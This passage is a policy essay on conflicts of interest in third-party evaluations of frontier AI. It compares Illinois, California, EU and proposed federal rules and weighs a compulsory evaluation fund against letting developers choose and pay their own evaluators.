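The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that this duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, good information security and a willingness to protect confidential information, but these criteria don't cover financial ties.

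The Code also entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests three levels of access, from asking a model questions to examining and retraining it. It also reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with no ties to a company can still produce a poor report if it has only a few days to work.

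The table compares the three state laws whose wording is quoted above with the EU Code.

| | Who must be evaluated | Who approves the evaluator | Ties and payments barred | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | A financial interest of either side in the other, and pay that depends on results | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Pay that depends on results, with other criteria still to come | The assessed company may |
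| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors register with the same agency | Any interest likely to impair independence, and job-seeking during the audit | No separate payer |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the riskiest models | Nobody | Evaluators must be independent of the developer | No separate payer |

### Proposals in Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have required very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, issue similar licences. It would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. Kalkar and colleagues do not list any prohibited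 ties or identify who pays under either proposal or under Connecticut's scheme.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the current versions. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. But it sets no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator could report a danger without being able to say the company had broken a rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

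The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose their evaluators. Federal rules on investments and job negotiations would apply to these evaluators, which would settle many questions about their ties to the companies. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if the state finds that the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

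Anthropic has also circulated a bill which, according to a report cited by Kalkar and colleagues, would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer gains more from choosing its evaluator when a single finding can have larger consequences.

### Three evaluators under the Illinois rules

Suppose three evaluators want to audit the same developer in Illinois. Alder is a small company that charges a fixed fee of $2m, and the developer provides 80 per cent of its income. Birch is a nonprofit that gets 60 per cent of its budget from a foundation that holds $5bn of the developer's shares. Cedar charges $2m for the audit but also earns $10m a year from the developer for software that monitors AI agents.

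Alder can do the audit. The act expressly allows a developer to pay its auditor, so an ordinary fee can't count as a forbidden financial interest. The act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. The accountants' code would require disclosure and safeguards when one client provides 15 per cent of Alder's income, and would normally make Alder give up the client after five years.

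Birch can probably do it too. The act bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer from having one in the auditor, but here the interest belongs to a donor. The act's rule on auditors doesn't mention indirect interests, whereas its definition of a company's affiliates covers those that control it "directly or indirectly". This weakens a possible argument that Birch has an indirect interest because its budget could fall with the share price. If the foundation gave Birch some of the shares, Birch would have to sell them before taking the job.

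Cedar is the hardest case. It owns no part of the developer, and the act lets a developer pay an auditor "for its services" without limiting these to auditing. But a business that earns $10m a year from a customer has a financial interest in keeping that customer happy. US law bars the auditors of listed companies from selling their clients several other kinds of service, but the Illinois act doesn't list any services that auditors are barred from selling.

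One counterargument could exclude all three. The act requires an "independent" audit that follows "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants' standards require independence in appearance as well as in fact, so the attorney general could argue that the act incorporates accountants' rules on fees and other services. No court has ruled on this, and it isn't clear which accounting rules apply to an audit of AI safety.

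California's laws would treat the three somewhat differently.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which depends on the developer's fees | Allowed | Fee allowed, but the agency would consider its effect on judgment | Doubtful, because the developer provides 80% of its income |
| Birch, which depends on a shareholder | Probably allowed | Up to the agency | Doubtful, because the rule covers any interest that could impair independence |
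| Cedar, which sells the developer other services | Unclear | Up to the agency | Probably barred |

Readers of an Illinois audit might not learn about these ties. The report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and disclose any conflicts of the people who worked on it. It is unclear whether the report must also disclose the firm's other contracts or its donors' shares.

A definition of "financial interest" could close most of these gaps. It could include affiliates, count all the auditor's business with the developer over the past two years, and cap that business at 15 per cent of the auditor's income. The report could also name any large donor with a substantial stake in the developer.

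### Four ways to take a company's money

Even with better definitions, the developer would still choose its auditor. Kalkar and colleagues look at how people in other fields have tried to fund work with companies' money without giving the companies control of it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Each year it draws up a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves. The board then bills companies and securities dealers for their shares of the cost. Payment is compulsory, and a company that refuses faces legal action. The fees fund inspections of auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A similar board for AI could catch poor evaluations without ending evaluators' dependence on developers.

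The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a "skilled person", usually a professional services firm, to review a bank or other financial business. The FCA decides what the review must cover, and either appoints the reviewer itself or has the business do so. In both cases the business pays and the reviewer reports to the FCA. This arrangement would suit investigations of AI incidents, because a regulator could order a review after an incident and would not need to run a permanent fund. The reviewer may still hope for other work from the industry, so the regulator should appoint the reviewer itself.

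The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American research organisation, studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In 2000 HEI published a reanalysis that confirmed a link between fine particles and early death, which industry groups had disputed. This is encouraging, but HEI studies pollution in general, so a carmaker has less to lose from such a study than an AI developer has from a report on its own model.

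Meta uses a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The trust initially received $130m over six years, and Meta can't take the money back. The trust's own legal entity holds the board members' contracts, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends one early. An AI evaluator funded this way could publish a harsh report without losing money already paid in. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, as Meta did in May 2026, so the protection weakens as the balance falls.

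### The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues combined parts of these models into a design for a compulsory fund. They work in AI evaluation, at organisations including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and could gain from a law that funded more evaluation. They also want IVOs to assess ordinary business uses of AI as well as frontier models, which would make the evaluation market much larger.

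The fund would work as follows.

1. A law makes developers pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their models will need. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the budget.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kinds of work. It also inspects a sample of their reports.
3. A separately governed administrator collects the money. It operates under the oversight body but has no say over who qualifies, and neither developers nor IVOs help to govern it.
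4. When a model needs an assessment, IVOs bid by submitting a plan of the questions, methods and evidence they would use. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules first checks whether each plan is good enough, and compares prices only among those that are.
5. The developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification. It can't choose a replacement.
6. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.

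The administrator would never see the findings, because knowing them might affect whom it hired next. A developer couldn't pass by withholding information, because the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. IVOs also couldn't sell advice to the companies they assess, which would exclude Cedar.

Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating assessments and responding to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original IVO could block this work. The reserve would pay for spot checks like those in Gujarat. Other money would pay for training, shared methods, public reporting and running the fund.

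Hardly any of these institutions exist yet for AI. The design also needs standards for what an IVO should test for, and somebody to settle disputes over access to information. A legislature that created only the fund could hire evaluators fairly but would have no good way to tell whether their work was sound.

### Safeguards that don't need a fund

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, agree that payment by the audited company is risky. As alternatives, they suggest a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, or payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in sensitive work. But they do not recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence about which would work best. In January 2026 they called for urgent research and hoped for progress by the end of the year.

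They find the idea of insurers paying auditors promising, because an insurer loses money if its auditor underestimates a risk. This is a good reason to trust an insurer's auditor on ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one on catastrophes, because the insurer pays only up to the policy limit and a large enough disaster would bankrupt it anyway.

Their other safeguards could start while companies are still paying:

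- Lead auditors own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit discloses any they have.
- Audit firms avoid depending on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.
- People wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee can do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor.
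- Standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for an auditor that asks for less access or freedom to publish.
- The lead auditor signs the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this improved results in financial auditing.

The Illinois act already requires the signature and a list of everyone involved. The biggest omission is a body like the PCAOB that could inspect auditors' work and ban those whose work is poor. Brundage and colleagues want to create one.

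### Objections to a common fund

Cost, the most obvious objection to a common fund, isn't very persuasive for the largest developers. A state agency estimated that running the scheme proposed in California's AB 1405 would cost $5m to $10m a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A fund that also hired evaluators would cost more. If, for example, it needed $45m a year and covered six developers with combined revenue of $150bn, a levy of 0.03 per cent of revenue would be enough. A developer with $500m in revenue would pay $150,000, and one with $50bn would pay $15m.

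The larger developer would supply a third of the fund's money, so it could cause a crisis by refusing to pay and fighting the bill in court. The fund would need enough in reserve to keep operating during a long lawsuit.

Slow assignment is a more serious problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the average gap between model releases at leading developers is about two months, and a round of bids, conflict checks and objections could easily take most of that. If the process delayed a launch, the developer would blame the evaluator and press it to hurry. The fund could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to each developer for two years at a time, before anyone knows which models will need testing. It would then need new bids only for unusual work.

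A fund may also have too few experts to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessments. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, the committee can only pick the other. A fund can pay for training, but new experts take years to learn the work.

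The California Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow, and warned that a registry would spread distrust if the audits were poor. The Chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point is a good one, because a badly tested model with an official certificate could be more dangerous than one without. This is a reason to start with a few well-understood tests and add others later.

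The companies could also capture the fund or its regulator. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and partners at the accounting firm KPMG over leaks about which of the firm's audits the board would inspect. Some of the staff had gone to work for KPMG, and another had hoped to. So a compulsory fee doesn't remove the influence of job offers, and the fund's staff would need cooling-off periods as much as the evaluators would.

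AI companies can also influence a law before it passes. Illinois lawmakers changed their bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others, clarifying auditors' qualifications and the rules for protecting company secrets. They also postponed the law from 2027 to 2028. California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise it on standards. Regulators need the engineers' technical knowledge, and the changes in Illinois may have improved the law. But the companies will usually have more people to send to such meetings than anyone else.

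A single fund could also narrow the range of opinions in the field. If its committee members all held the same view of which dangers matter, evaluators with other views might never win a contract. Philanthropists should therefore keep supporting some evaluators outside the fund, and the law shouldn't stop those evaluators from publishing.

Finally, a fund is vulnerable to whoever controls its budget. The SEC appoints and can remove the PCAOB's members, and it replaced the chair in 2021 and 2025. The House of Representatives also voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, though that plan didn't become law. A government that wanted AI companies to grow faster could similarly underfund an evaluation fund, and one that disliked a particular developer could send it the harshest evaluators. Multi-year budgets and staggered terms for committee members would help. A fund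 run jointly by several states or countries would be harder for any one government to control, but much harder to create.

### The case for letting companies choose and pay

A company that chooses its own evaluator can start quickly, and it knows which parts of its systems are unusual and who understands them. It may show more to people it trusts, which matters a lot where the law doesn't specify what an evaluator can see. Competition for clients can encourage evaluators to develop better tests, whereas a committee may keep rehiring those whose methods it already knows.

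Financial auditing already works this way and is the main precedent. A strict version for AI would combine a fixed fee, a cap on income from any one client, a ban on selling that client other services, standard terms of access and inspections by an outside board. These rules would probably take less time to set up than a fund.

Independence rules work best where an inspector can tell a good audit from a bad one, but AI evaluation doesn't yet have the settled standards this requires. Developers could therefore choose lenient evaluators, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008.

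This suggests that the rules should depend on the kind of work. A developer could reasonably choose and pay for an audit of whether it published its safety framework on time and followed its procedures, which is much of what Illinois requires. Someone other than the developer should choose who judges how dangerous an unreleased model is and who investigates an incident.

Who chooses the evaluator matters more than who handles the money, and a state can take over the choice without creating a fund. The FCA already appoints some reviewers and makes the business pay. Illinois could do much the same with a small amendment. From 2027 its emergency management agency will bill large developers for a proportionate share of the cost of running the act. The legislature could let the agency assign auditors from an approved list and add their fees to the bill.
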